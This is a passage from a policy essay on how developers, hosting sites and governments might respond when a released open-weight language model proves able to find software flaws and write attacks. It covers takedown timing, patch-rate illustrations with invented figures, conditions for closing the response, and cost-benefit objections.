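### A model found dangerous three weeks after release

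Suppose a developer publishes a language model and, three weeks later, outside researchers show that it is much better at hacking than the developer's tests suggested. With its refusals removed, the model can find unknown flaws in a popular program for remote access to office networks and write working attacks. Users have already downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times. Day 1 is the day the researchers tell the developer.

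| Time | Developer and hosting sites | Defenders and government | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Reproduce the finding; stop downloads; ask other sites to remove the model and its variants | Warn the makers of the software privately; alert the national cyber agency | Who leads the response |
| Week 1 | Test for other dangers without safeguards; publish a signed replacement | Release the first patch; disconnect machines that cannot wait | Whether removal is still a realistic aim |
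| Month 1 | Share test results with the defenders who need them | Pursue unpatched machines; help victims; test screening and other defences | Which protections should become permanent |
| Month 6 | Repeat the tests with newer techniques | Test defences against the latest public models | Whether to close the response |

On day 1, the developer should privately warn the software's makers, the government and the main hosting sites, and remove the model within hours. It should not wait for a patch, since downloads would continue in the meantime. The private warnings should come first because a public takedown warns well-meaning users but also tells criminals which model to look for. CISA gives similar advice about intrusions, where a clumsy response can alert the attacker. After the takedown, the developer should announce what has happened, leaving out the technique that produced the attacks.

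The developer should also alert the authorities before it is sure how serious the problem is. US federal agencies must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred. A developer could adopt the same limit, starting when it receives a credible report about a published model.

By the end of the first week, responders need to decide whether removal is still their main aim, using a test they should have set beforehand. For example, they might give up on full removal if the model appears on BitTorrent or on two sites that refuse to delete it. A popular model would probably meet that condition before day 1, as LLaMA did within about a week of its release. Once it is met, responders would keep requesting takedowns but move most of their staff to protecting the remote-access program's users.

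The next few weeks depend mainly on how fast those users install the patch. Suppose 100,000 servers run the program and its makers release a patch on day 7. Nobody maintains 2,000 of the servers, so these will never get it. At an ordinary pace, users patch half of the other unpatched servers every 30 days. An urgent campaign, with automatic updates and phone calls to large users, shortens that to five days.

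| Day | Unpatched servers, ordinary pace | Unpatched servers, urgent campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 59,600 | 6,000 |
| 180 | 3,800 | 2,000 |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why responders should put so much effort into the first month. The campaign makes a difference of more than 53,000 servers on day 30, but only 1,800 by month 6. The 2,000 neglected servers remain in both cases. Internet providers might be able to block outside access to them or contact their owners. In CISA's terms, those servers would then be Mitigated but not Remediated.

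After the first patch, the software's makers should use the model themselves to look for more flaws and record how many new ones it finds each week. If that number falls towards zero, the software is becoming safer against this model. If it stays level, responders may need to ask users to replace the software.

At month 6, testers should try the techniques that people have developed since the release. By then, a newer open-weight model may be just as good at hacking, since open-weight models have not lagged far behind the best models. In that case, the response to the original model would become part of the general defence against all such models, under whichever agency runs the new baseline.

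### Deciding when the response is over

Once weights have been copied, responders cannot use eradication as the sign that they have finished. CISA's incident playbook offers a precedent for a different test. An agency has to send updates until it has completed eradication or CISA agrees that the incident is closed, so closure can rest on an official's judgement.

Concordia AI and Z.ai offer some principles for that judgement. They assess a published model's risk by where people use it, who might misuse it and what it can do, then compare that risk with society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. The risk is unacceptable when it exceeds that resilience, so the same model can be acceptable in one place or year and unacceptable in another. Responders can therefore make the risk acceptable again by strengthening defences, even if every copy of the model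 survives.

A response could close when it meets five conditions:

- Testers have tried the model without its safeguards on every serious harm they consider plausible, and three months of further testing have found no important new ability.
- Responders have labelled each combination of harm and target, and have told the owners of anything still exposed.
- A named public official has accepted the remaining risk and published the reasons.
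- An organisation has the duty and the money to keep up the permanent protections.
- The official has announced what would reopen the response, such as a new technique that makes the model more dangerous, a serious attack that investigators trace to it, or the failure of a protection.

The official needs a rough estimate of how much risk remains. Suppose the model would have caused an extra $400 million of damage a year, and protection has reduced that to $30 million. The next measure would cost $20 million a year and prevent $5 million of damage. Accepting the remaining damage is reasonable, because the official could spend the $20 million better elsewhere. If the next measure cost $2 million, closing the response would be premature.

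This calculation suits frequent harms such as fraud and ransomware, for which people can estimate the damage, but it is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Nobody can reliably estimate the annual chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and a small change in the estimate could reverse the decision. For such dangers it would be safer to keep the response open until independent specialists agree that the model adds little to what people could already do.

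The developer should not be the one to accept the risk, because most of it falls on other people. A software company that leaves its own machines unpatched suffers some of the harm from an attack, but the developer of a leaked model may suffer none when someone uses the model against a hospital.

### Objections to planning for copies that survive

A plan that assumes copies will survive could lead responders to stop looking for them too soon. This would matter most after a theft, when a single copy might still be on a server that the police could seize. Responders can reduce this risk by starting protection and removal together, and by deciding in advance what evidence would justify ending removal. A rumour that others have the file should not be enough. The two efforts need mostly different people, since lawyers and police pursue the copies while software makers and hospitals work on defences.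 Competition for staff and attention could still weaken both, so a government would have to fund them separately.

Defence may also fail to keep pace. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may raise challenges faster than society can implement solutions, and that some damage may be irreversible even if the pathway to harm is open only briefly. They point out that measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its dangers were widely understood. Project Glasswing's backlog of unpatched flaws supports this worry, since volunteers could not fix software as quickly as a model found flaws in it.

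Switching off exposed services gives defenders some protection in the meantime, and so does the early lead of the best hosted models, if defenders get access to them. Neither is certain to be enough. If a model kept finding serious flaws faster than anyone could fix them, responders could never meet the conditions for closing the incident. They would have to choose between living with frequent attacks and permanently disconnecting some systems from the internet.

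Some vulnerabilities cannot be patched. For example, defenders can make a dangerous pathogen harder to produce, but they cannot make people immune in advance to one that nobody has seen before. In such cases, the value of partial protection depends on the number of attempted attacks and how bad one success would be. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of being stopped, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − pⁿ.

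| Chance of stopping each attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 96% |
| 99% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 3% |

Stopping 90% of attempts would be an excellent result against fraud, but it would probably not prevent disaster if there were many attempts to cause a pandemic. Real attempts would be few, and most would fail for other reasons, such as a lack of laboratory skill. Even so, a mitigation-only response is weakest against pandemics, and the emphasis on prevention in Wasil and colleagues is most convincing there.

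The last objection is that a good response could make developers less careful. A company might argue that it can publish a risky model because hospitals, software makers and the police will deal with the consequences. It could cite Bernardi and colleagues, who write that adaptation can reduce the harm from openly releasing weights and so help society enjoy the benefits.

The earlier invented example comparing publishing with waiting can test this argument. Publishing brought benefits of 100 and a 5% chance of harm of 3,000, so without a recall it was worth −50, against 90.25 for waiting. If a response prevents half the harm, the value of publishing at once rises to 100 − (0.05 × 1,500) = 25. Publishing now looks worthwhile, consistent with the objection, but it is still much worse than waiting. For publishing to match waiting, the response would have to prevent about 94% of the harm, reducing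 it from 3,000 to 195.

A developer may not reason this way if it gets most of the benefits and others suffer most of the harm. Governments could change that by making developers of highly capable models pay part of the cost of a response, or requiring them to agree on a funded response plan before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that irreversible release makes every action beforehand more important. Writing the response plan would be one such action. A developer that could not say who would protect the likely targets, or how long that would take, would have a good reason to keep the weights on its own servers.
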